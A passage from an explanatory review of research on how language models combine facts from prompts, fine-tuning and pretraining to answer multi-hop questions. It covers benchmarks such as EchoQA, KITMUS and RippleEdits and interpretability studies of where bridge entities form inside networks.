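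*Masking in Multi-hop QA* provides a test with open answers and a newer model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers removed the document that supports the first hop and left the rest of the prompt in place. They also asked the first-hop question separately to find out whether the model could answer it from memory. These are the results for two-hop questions:

| First hop in memory? | Response | All documents | First-hop document removed |
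|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answer only | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| No | Answer only | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| Yes | Written reasoning | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| No | Written reasoning | 40.3% | 14.8% |

When the model answered at once, removing the document barely lowered its accuracy if it had the first hop stored. This could reflect successful composition, but many of the correct answers in the first row may be guesses. In the second row, the model had no apparent source for the first hop and still got 20.8% of questions right, probably by picking a plausible answer from the remaining documents. The results with written reasoning are more convincing, since removing the document lowered accuracy by 10 points when the model had the fact stored and by over 25 when it didn't.

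### A first hop in the prompt

*The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022) puts the first hop in the prompt. In one text, Servin is a judge and Kea is a baker, and the two meet at a park. "He" is happy to relax after a long day of deciding cases in a law court, and the model has to work out whether "he" is Servin or Kea. The text gives Servin's job but doesn't explain what judges do.

They tested three placements of the background fact about the job:

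- The fact is only in the weights, as in the example.
- The fact is in the weights and the prompt also states it.
- The fact is only in the prompt, because the researchers invented the job, the work it involves, or both.

The people in the texts were invented in every version, so their jobs were always in-context facts. Six human participants identified the right person more than 90% of the time when they had the necessary facts. When they had neither the jobs nor the background facts, most said the question had no answer, so the texts contained no obvious clues.

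The models were older systems built to work out what pronouns refer to. After ordinary training for that task, none did better than guessing when the background fact was only in the weights. The best, BERT4Coref, was right 43% of the time with two people in the text and 14% with four. These scores are below the 50% and 25% expected from guessing because the systems didn't have to choose one of the people.

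Training on 2,000 examples of the new task raised BERT4Coref's score to 99% with two people and 94% with four. It probably learned a general method, since the test texts used different names, jobs and sentence templates from the training texts. C2F, a system built on an earlier language model, reached 52% and 48%, perhaps partly because its language model lacked some of the facts. In a separate check, BERT ranked the right job first for 90% of job descriptions, while C2F's language model did so for 45%.

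BERT4Coref did slightly better, at 96%, when the prompt for four people repeated the real background facts. Accuracy was much lower with invented facts. When the work was described in nonsense words, as in "the work of a mirituer is ehemting smorbtly", accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing, although a person can solve the same puzzle by noticing that the nonsense phrase appears twice. When the work was described in real words, accuracy was between 38% and 48%, even for some jobs with nonsense names. Arodi and colleagues suggest that BERT splits unfamiliar words into meaningless pieces and can't represent them well. The failure is therefore better evidence about how BERT handles nonsense words than about whether it matters if a fact is in the prompt or the weights.

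A model can answer a KITMUS question by starting from either end of the chain. It can start with Servin, read that he is a judge and recall what judges do. It can also start with "deciding cases", recall that judges do this and look for a judge in the text. The stored fact is then the first hop, so KITMUS doesn't purely test cases where the first hop is in the prompt. An open question about Russ's spouse gives only one end of the chain, so the model has to start there.

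### Stored facts that go unused

Arodi and colleagues distinguish between combining facts that complement each other and choosing between facts that conflict. For example, a prompt might say that Servin is a judge, while the model's weights store what judges do. Both facts can be true, and the model needs both to answer. The facts conflict if the prompt names one president and the weights store another, so the model's answer can rely on only one of them. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

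*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, EchoQA, that separates the two cases. In its example of complementary facts, the prompt says that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet he was born on. The prompt supplies the first hop, and the model has to recall that the Earth is spherical. For each model, the researchers first removed questions that relied on stored facts the model couldn't recall.

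All six models tested did much worse when the prompt contained only the new fact than when it contained both facts. The multiple-choice questions included an "unknown" option, and the table shows how often three of the models chose it on questions about invented organisms derived from real ones.

| What the prompt contained | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 66% | 36% | 24% |
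| The new fact | 46% | 60% | 63% |
| The new fact, with a stronger instruction to use memory | 35% | 27% | 24% |
| Both facts | 21% | 8% | Less than 1% |

GPT-4o and Llama answered "unknown" more often when the prompt contained a relevant fact, although the instructions already asked them to combine the given information with their own knowledge. These answers became much less common when the stronger instruction told them that the given information was insufficient. This suggests that the models had often treated the prompt as the only permitted source, much as RoBERTa did when its training prompts always contained every category fact. Accuracy also improved with the stronger instruction but stayed well below the level with both facts in the prompt, so reluctance to use stored knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

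Cheng and colleagues examined 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly without the new fact and wrongly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer choices, and even responded that it lacked enough information. Some of the earlier correct answers were probably inferred from an organism's name, so not all of these cases show that the model stopped using a stored fact. The researchers suspect the later stages of training are responsible, because those stages teach models to answer from either a supplied text or memory, but rarely both.

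The models in this experiment could write out their reasoning, so having to complete both hops in one forward pass doesn't explain the failures. Writing out reasoning doesn't help a model that never writes down the relevant stored fact. The models were nearly twice as accurate with commonsense facts as with scientific ones, possibly because commonsense facts appear more often in training text.

The results seem to conflict with those for Qwen2.5 7B, which used stored first hops despite instructions to rely only on the documents. The "unknown" option may explain some of the difference, since it gives a model an alternative to recalling a fact or guessing. The experiments also differ in the kind of fact and in the order of the stored and supplied facts, so neither result establishes which order is easier.

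### New premises and false premises

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models a premise to assume, then asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, on which guessing would score 50%. When a question needs the premise, the premise supplies the first hop and the model has to recall what follows from it. They tested GPT-4o, with and without written reasoning, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples that included written reasoning.

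| Premise | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored facts | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds a fact | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts stored facts | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
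| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and almost 100% for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o before fine-tuning |

The second row shows a failure to combine complementary facts. Any of these models can recall that vegetables are healthy, and the premise supplies the rest. Fine-tuning largely corrected this failure but hardly affected the third row, where a model has to set aside its stored knowledge about rain but use that about deserts and cacti. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the second case is a weaker form of the third, because a model has probably learned that rain doesn't usually change what children eat.

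Llama 3.1 8B followed a similar pattern, except that fine-tuning lowered its accuracy when the premise was irrelevant. A small amount of fine-tuning can apparently teach a model to use premises but not when to ignore them.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the low scores. The direct version asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. A model that answered "no" because rain doesn't really improve anyone's health might have been answering a different question from the one intended. Language models generated the chains of events, so some expected answers may also be debatable.

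EchoQA gives the opposite result when the prompt contradicts a stored fact. When asked directly about that fact, most models kept their stored answer in at most about a tenth of cases. Yet *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that studies find models often ignore text that conflicts with their stored facts.

Some of this disagreement comes from which facts were tested. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that, in all five models tested, the more firmly a model had learned a fact, the less often it followed a prompt that contradicted it. A Llama model followed the prompt 84.6% of the time for the facts it held least firmly and 53.8% for those it held most firmly. In EchoQA, models also kept their stored answers nearly twice as often for the most popular topics as for the least popular.

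The tasks also differ. A model can answer EchoQA's questions about conflicts by copying from the text, but Yamin's questions require it to accept the false premise and then recall something that follows from it. A model can therefore readily repeat a false statement and still reason poorly from it.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, show that conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge causes errors even when a model doesn't need to recall anything. They gave 11 models logical arguments whose premises were all in the prompt and told them to reason only from those premises. The models wrote out their reasoning and averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusions agreed with common knowledge, but 58% when the conclusions contradicted it (for example, that pigs are birds).

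Negation widened this gap to more than 30 points for some kinds of argument, but longer chains of reasoning did not widen it. Asking the models to judge whether a conclusion was believable before judging whether it followed halved the average gap to 7 points. Since the prompt contained every necessary premise, the gap reflects difficulty choosing between conflicting facts, unlike the "unknown" answers in EchoQA, which reflect difficulty combining complementary ones.

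In tests of knowledge editing, the prompt states a new fact that usually replaces a stored one, and the model has to combine it with other stored facts. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reran the RippleEdits benchmark with newer editing methods. Supplying the new fact in the prompt still gave the best results. On Qwen2.5 7B it scored 0.44, which leaves most of the problem unsolved, while three methods that edit weights or add an adapter scored 0.14 to 0.17.

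Showing a model how to break a question into steps can help more than just telling it the new fact. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on MQuAKE questions about false facts. The model answered 20.6% correctly when the prompt began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. Adding an instruction to think step by step made no difference (20.0%), but adding five worked examples raised accuracy to 87.3%. The researchers took the examples from the same benchmark, choosing those most similar to each question, and counted a success if the model correctly answered any of three versions of a question. These choices favor a high score, and the test measures written reasoning, but the result suggests that Vicuna had stored many of the necessary facts and did not use them without the examples.

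### Comparing the two orders

A fair comparison of the two orders would use the same pairs of facts and change only which fact is in the prompt. No one seems to have done this with a large language model. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, comes close because it pairs each new fact with stored facts that come before it in a chain and with others that come after it. But the two tests use different questions and stored facts, so they may also differ in difficulty.

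Yamin and colleagues made the nearest direct comparison, using small transformers that they trained from scratch on an invented network of facts. They continued the training until the transformers could combine pairs of stored facts that they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned them on two-hop questions that came with a false premise, in equal numbers of three kinds:

- The premise changes the first hop, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?"
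- The premise changes the second hop, as in "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"
- The premise is irrelevant, as in a question about the Eiffel Tower that begins by moving New York to Canada.

The second kind should be harder, because a model must recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris before it can connect the premise to the question. The transformers in the experiment quickly became accurate on it by learning to repeat the last entity in the premise, which is always the right answer to such questions. They never did well on the third kind, where repeating the last entity gives the wrong answer, "Canada". Their high accuracy on questions with a stored first hop therefore didn't show that they had used the stored fact.

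The same transformers reached 100% accuracy when Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned them to write out the steps between stored facts, so forgetting during fine-tuning doesn't explain the poor results. The timing of the training mattered more, since accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question when the researchers mixed questions with false premises into the original training. A transformer can evidently handle both orders, and ignore an irrelevant premise, if it learns to do so while it is still learning the facts.

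## Can a newly taught fact be combined with one from pretraining?

Llama 3 8B scored zero when it had to combine two invented facts without written reasoning, but it can sometimes combine an invented fact with one it learned in pretraining. Since one of the facts is invented, a shortcut can't explain this success. Other studies suggest the result depends on where fine-tuning stores the new fact and on how the model represents facts from pretraining.

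### Invented people and real programming languages

Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that link invented people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, then asked questions about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The fine-tuning text doesn't mention Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model has to get his name from pretraining.

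| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New fact alone | Over 99% |
| Pretrained fact alone | About 65% |
| Both facts combined, answered directly | About 20% |

Accuracy varied widely across the 63 question types in the averages. If the model got two-hop questions right only when it could recall the pretrained fact, it correctly answered about three in ten of the questions for which it had the necessary facts (20/65), a compositionality gap of roughly 70%. Some correct answers could be guesses, but the loss was well below its level on shuffled answers, so the model had linked particular people to particular answers.

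Llama's training data offered less help here than in the experiment with two invented facts. It included no examples of two-hop questions and only one wording of each new fact. Training also took 20 passes through the data instead of one, and the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment) was about 13 times lower. In preliminary tests, the number of passes, the learning rate and the number of wordings did not account for the gap between the two experiments.

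Balesni and colleagues found the success surprising and could not explain it. They point out that a difference in how fine-tuning and pretraining store facts wouldn't explain why a model can combine a fact learned in one with a fact learned in the other.

### Where the network stores the new fact

The experiment builds on earlier work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They taught OLMo 7B facts about 20 invented people and tested both orders:

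- **New first hop:** The model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and has to name the language that people in his city speak.
- **New second hop:** The model learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

They ranked the right answer among the 20 possible ones by probability, with 0 as the top rank. Random ordering would give an average rank of 9.5. After fine-tuning, the average rank was 0.00 when the newly taught fact was the first hop and 1.80 when it was the second. This test is more lenient than Balesni's because the right answer is ranked against only 19 others.

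To explain these results, Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of components work together, where a component is a feed-forward network or an attention head at a particular layer and token. Informative components store the new fact as changes in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into a signal that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved information into an answer, for example by getting from Tokyo to Japanese.

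The researchers located each group by mixing parts of the original and fine-tuned networks and measuring the log-probability of the right answer:

1. To find informative components, they put one component's fine-tuned weights into the original network. If the right answer became more probable, that component stored something useful about the new fact.
2. To find downstream components, they kept a component's original weights but gave it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned network. A downstream component makes the right answer more probable because it can already process the new information.
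3. To find upstream components, they replaced a component's output with its average value and measured the damage. An upstream component matters more when the layers above it have their fine-tuned weights, because those layers need its signal to retrieve the new fact.

Testing every component this way would take too long, so they used linear approximations of the three measures.

When John Doe's home was the new fact, the informative components were mainly feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. The downstream components were in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt. When the mayor was the new fact, the late layers at the last token stored it, and the upstream components were in earlier layers at the landmark's name. One would expect this pattern if the network recalls the first hop and then the second.

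Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing some of OLMo's 32 layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop question, where lower is better.

| Frozen layers | New first hop | New second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With either block frozen, OLMo still recalled the new facts perfectly when asked about them alone. Fine-tuning can therefore store a fact in several places. But a new first hop is useful only if later layers can act on it, and a new second hop is useful only if earlier layers have already identified the bridge entity. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also describes two routes to fine-tuned facts, one at the tokens that name an entity and one at the last token before the answer. Some facts need both routes, while for others either is enough.

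These results may explain why one of the attempted repairs for two invented facts failed. Balesni and colleagues trained the second hop into layers 12 to 24 of Llama's 32. In OLMo, a new second hop was of little use when fine-tuning could change only the first 24 layers. The repair may have stored the second hop in layers that were too early, although the two models differ.

The learning rate also mattered. At about three times the best rate, OLMo learned the new facts just as well but was much worse at drawing conclusions from them, so a failure to combine facts in one fine-tuning run is weak evidence that a model can't combine them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same general patterns as OLMo, but more weakly, and they did worse with a new second hop than with a new first hop.

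### Why the order of training matters

Downstream components have to exist before fine-tuning, yet they can process facts that the model learns later. Feng and colleagues suggest that these components form when a model is trained on the consequences of facts it has already stored. Suppose a model has stored that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a statement that this person speaks Japanese. It can memorise the language, or it can learn to infer the language from the stored city. If it is trained on the language first, it has no stored city to use and can only memorise.

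To test this, the researchers invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both the facts and the implications for 80 people, in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or mixed together. They then trained it on only the facts for 20 new people and tested whether it could name their animals.

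OLMo learned the training statements in all three orders, but it was much worse at naming the new people's animals when it had seen the implications first. Even then, it did somewhat better than before it learned their cities. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of another mechanism, which they have not identified.

They also isolated the weight change from training a model on the implications after it had learned the facts. They added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the weight change from a model that had learned the implications alone improved the rank only to 8.38. The first weight change must therefore have contained a general step from city to animal. It also made the original animals more probable, so the model had memorised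 some of them too.

The new people lived in the same 20 cities as the old ones, so OLMo had already been trained to get from Tokyo to "tiger" for several people. The experiment shows that a model can learn a reusable second step for a particular bridge entity, but not that it can then chain any two facts. In Balesni's experiment with two invented facts, the model had no such training with the bridge entities in the test questions.

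### One mechanism for valid and false conclusions

A model that learns such steps from examples can learn false ones in the same way as true ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this is why fine-tuning on new facts can lead a model to make correct inferences but also make it more likely to state falsehoods. If the training data says that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, the model may infer that Raul speaks French. If the data says instead that Alice codes in Java, the model may infer that Raul does too.

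The study fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. Every person had a first attribute, such as a city, but only 20% also had a second, such as a language. The models then had to give the second attribute for the other 80%. One dataset paired cities with their real languages, another paired the same cities with the wrong languages, and three used arbitrary pairings, such as sports with kinds of music.

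The right answer was ranked against nine others, counting from 0, so random ordering would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only which kind of word to answer with would average 2. With the real languages, all five models averaged 0.13 or lower. Of the 20 combinations of a model and a false or arbitrary pairing, ten averaged below 1 and three averaged above 2. Models can therefore learn arbitrary associations from a few examples, though much less reliably than ones that agree with pretraining. Calling these conclusions hallucinations is a little harsh, since the pairing held for every person whose second attribute the model had seen.

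Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer transformer. An attention layer uses one matrix to produce values and another to turn the result into an output. Theorists often multiply these into a single matrix, which can represent the same functions, but training leads to a different solution. Training the single matrix leaves the weights that would link Raul to a particular language at zero. When the two matrices are kept separate, training favours weights that contain few independent patterns. The model then tends to assign the same language to people who share a city, including people whose language was not in the training data.

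Under certain conditions, they prove that for a person whose language is missing from the training data, the right answer's score exceeds any wrong answer's by at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people in each city whose language the model has seen, and m_test is the number whose language it has not. The scale is set so that this lead is at least 1 for the training examples. If the model has seen the language of one person in five, the guaranteed lead is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. The guarantee depends on the ratio and not on the total number of examples, which fits the finding that a few examples are enough.

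This result qualifies the proof by Zhu and colleagues that training on two links doesn't create the indirect one, because that proof uses a single matrix. But the problem remains for Russ, Hay and Showing. No one else in the training data is married to Hay, so m_train is zero and the lead is no longer guaranteed.

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, found a related pattern in language models' outputs. A linear transformation can convert a model's scores for the next word after "X lives in the city of" into its scores after "X lives in the country of". An updated fact leads to correct conclusions when such a transformation matches real relationships, and to false ones when it doesn't.

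### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

A model may be able to recall a fact without being able to use it in later learning. In a 2023 paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, a model predicted the facts in its training biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it couldn't answer questions about the other half. Adding varied versions of the biographies to the pretraining data improved accuracy on those questions.

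Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this difference in ordinary pretrained models. They call a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. To measure this, they took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places, presented as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents. They then tested whether, for example, a model that had learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab would also answer "crab" for Munich.

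The researchers compared the results with two measurements of the model before fine-tuning. Recall is how often the model picks the right continent when asked. Linear readability is how well a simple classifier can identify the continent from the model's representation of the place. The classifier reduces the representation to 16 numbers, z, and computes softmax(Wz + b), which takes a weighted sum for each continent and converts the sums into probabilities. They tested the classifier on places it had not trained on, then subtracted from its score the score it would get by always choosing the most common answer.

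Across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, linear readability predicted generalisation much better than recall did. Within each model, its correlation with generalisation was 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. Readability's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus.

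The models' errors support the same conclusion. Of the wrong answers, 21.5% were among the classifier's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the original model's top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors therefore had some other cause.

Part of the correlation is expected. A classifier performs the same whether a label is called "Europe" or "crab", so linear readability also measures how well a classifier could learn the new labels. The result suggests that fine-tuning learns them in much the same way, by using features that European places already share, without needing to recall "Europe". Mehri and Schütze distinguish this kind of statistical generalisation from questions whose answers follow necessarily from known facts, such as two-hop questions. They did not vary a relation's readability to test whether generalisation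 changed with it.

### Is it the fact or the bridge entity?

Whether a pretrained fact can be combined with a new one seems to depend on how easily the network can read the pretrained fact from its representation of the subject. Being able to state the fact is a weaker sign of this. That could explain why Llama used some pretrained facts in Balesni's two-hop questions and not others. No one has yet checked whether linear readability predicts which of the 63 question types Llama answered well.

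It wouldn't fully explain why two invented facts fail to combine. In Feng's experiments, either hop could be the new one, so neither position requires a pretrained fact. But the bridge entity was always real, as it was in Balesni's successful experiment. Llama learned about Scala in pretraining but about Hay only in fine-tuning, so a familiar bridge entity may make the combination possible.

An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching a model two new facts about a familiar bridge entity. One document would describe Scala as Nadia's favourite language, and another would describe an invented mascot for Scala. If the model could then name the mascot of Nadia's favourite language without writing out its reasoning, a familiar bridge entity would be enough for it to combine two new facts. If it couldn't, at least one of the facts would probably have to come from pretraining.

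## Where inside the network does the chain break?

Feng's experiments with frozen layers suggest that a fact is useful in a two-hop question only if the network stores it in suitable layers. Researchers have more specific explanations for why a network fails to combine facts that it can recall separately. It may identify the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could supply the second fact. It may have stored the second fact only in layers too early to use the bridge entity. Or it may represent the bridge entity in a form that lets it produce the entity's name but not look up facts about the entity.

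### Signs of an internal chain

All these explanations require networks to answer at least some two-hop questions through the bridge entity. Before building SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and passed it straight to the network's output step, which gave a probability for the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then repeated this with another song, such as "Thriller". In the best layer, the right song gave the name a higher probability than the other song did for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

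To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the vector in the direction that most increased the probability of the name. The model's prediction moved closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. The second hop therefore did not improve with model size, although the first hop did. They suggest that this may be why Press found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger models.

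Both tests count any change in the right direction, however small, so they can detect a chain that barely affects the answer. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the largest model passed the first test almost every time and the second 82% of the time. This fits the later SOCRATES results, in which models did best when the bridge entity was a country.

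Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a single example more closely. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced which internal features contributed to the answer, then altered those features to test the resulting hypothesis. They found an intermediate step between Dallas and the answer, Austin, that represents Texas and that they could manipulate. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so one correct answer can draw on both a chain and a shortcut.

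### Does the bridge entity form too late?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared two-hop questions that models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer", and tested a few hundred questions of each kind on six models.

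The experiments used Patchscopes, a method that gets a model to put one of its own vectors into words. It takes the vector at "Imagine" from some layer and inserts it into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the vector encodes the bridge entity. The bridge entity usually appeared at "Imagine" in the early layers, and the answer, Yoko Ono, appeared at the last word of the original prompt in later layers.

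If the bridge entity appears too late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. They run the prompt and record a token's vector at a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. They run the same prompt again, but replace that token's vector at an earlier layer, such as layer 5, with the recorded one.
3. They let the remaining layers run and check the answer.

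The vector now passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time, much as in a looped network, which reuses its layers by design. If the early layers hold the second fact, the network has another chance to retrieve it.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first appears, right answers | Bridge entity first appears, wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected by patching at "Imagine" | Wrong answers corrected by patching at the last word |
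|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 7.7 | Layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | Layer 27.1 | Layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Layer 5.4 | Layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | Layer 5.0 | Layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, but Biran and colleagues counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, so each question got hundreds of attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't practical, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. The results show that the network often holds what it needs to answer correctly, but they don't show how often it failed because a step came too late.

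The direct evidence that the bridge entity appears too late is weaker. In four of the six models, it appeared later when the answer was wrong than when it was right, by at most three layers on average. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found it in 46% of both the right and the wrong cases, so its presence at "Imagine" is evidently not enough for the second hop to succeed.

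### Do the hops happen in order?

Averages can also hide exceptions to the order of the two hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, Llama's bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. But among individual questions for which both appeared, the answer came first in 37%. The share in which the answer appeared before the first bridge entity rose to 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions.

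Liu and colleagues conclude that networks don't always work through the hops in order. They propose that early layers recall many entities related to the question as candidates, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

Some of the reversals may be measurement errors. Given a vector from an early layer, Patchscopes can produce the name of a common country or city at random, and this may happen to match the answer. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues filtered out the responses least related to the question. On four-hop questions in Llama, the answer appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity without filtering, 0.8 layers before it with one filter, and 0.2 with another. In GPT-J, the answer never appeared before the first bridge entity on average.

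An entity that Patchscopes can find also may not affect the answer. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced individual activations with those from a run where they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the prompt did more damage than disrupting them at the subject, as expected if early traces of the answer matter. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less damage. These early traces therefore seem to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model.

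They also offer a different explanation for back-patching. Moving a later vector to an early layer may strengthen a weak trace of the answer rather than give the network more time for the second hop. Back-patching can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that it will produce more right answers.

The sequence is clearer in the small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on symbolic facts. Once the bridge entity was in place at layer 5, the vector at the second relation's token began to encode the relation less strongly and the answer more strongly. Large pretrained models may use such a sequence for some questions and a less strictly ordered process for others.

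### Does the network need two copies of each fact?

A program could answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" by using one lookup function twice, first to find Bob's mother and then to find her boss. A transformer can't return to its lower layers during a forward pass, so it may need a second copy of the facts in higher layers. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information networks store.

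Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to other people. Identifying one person takes log₂ N bits, and the total number of bits needed to answer every two-hop question depends on the method. The example uses N = 10,000 and R = 17, and leaves out the bits needed to store people's names.

| Method | Bits needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use one copy of each fact twice | NR log₂ N | 2.3 million |
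| Keep two copies of each fact | 2NR log₂ N | 4.5 million |
| Memorise the answer to every two-hop question | NR² log₂ N | 38 million |

Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer stores about 2 bits per parameter, so networks that keep two copies of each fact should hold about half as many facts as networks that need only one. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on invented people whose relations were random. When the networks answered directly, their capacity fitted the two-copy prediction better than either alternative. When they wrote out the bridge entity first, their capacity was close to the one-copy prediction, as expected if the network can use the same lookup again.

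This evidence is indirect because it depends on both the assumed method and the figure of 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter in their own tests on single facts. The two-hop networks also approached the expected limit over only part of the range of sizes.

A second test doesn't depend on these estimates. The networks saw every fact in a single-fact question during training, but the researchers kept some facts from appearing as the first hop, or as the second hop, in any two-hop training question. The networks could answer a new two-hop question if they had seen its first fact as a first hop and its second fact as a second hop in other questions, and failed otherwise. Learning a fact through single-fact questions was not enough for the networks to use it in both positions.

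The model had also seen the facts in Balesni's 243 test triplets only in single-fact questions. But a missing second copy can't easily explain why Balesni's team failed to fix the problem by training the marriages into lower layers than the birthplaces, since one copy of each fact should then have been enough.

Johnston and colleagues also searched for the bridge entity with linear classifiers trained on the networks' activations. The classifiers recovered it no better from networks that answered new two-hop questions than from networks that had only memorised answers. Zhang's small transformer, by contrast, showed clear signs of a bridge entity. Johnston's networks may have represented the bridge entity in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, so a failed search is weak evidence that a network skipped it.

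### Is the bridge entity in the wrong form?

Balesni and colleagues suspected that when a network produces "Hay" as an answer, it represents the name in a form that doesn't work for looking up Hay's birthplace. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that this can happen in a highly simplified transformer. After the transformer learns that A maps to B and B maps to C, its output vector for B is almost at right angles to its input vector for B. It can recall each fact perfectly but can't combine them unless its training also includes examples that map B to itself.

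*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests the idea in pretrained models. It is a single-author preprint, so its large claims need independent confirmation, but its interventions address the question of form more directly than earlier work.

Shi changed one fact at a time by fine-tuning. In one example, the model learned that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and was then asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. It had learned the new fact, but it answered with the bridge entity, "Latvia", instead of using the fact to find the language.

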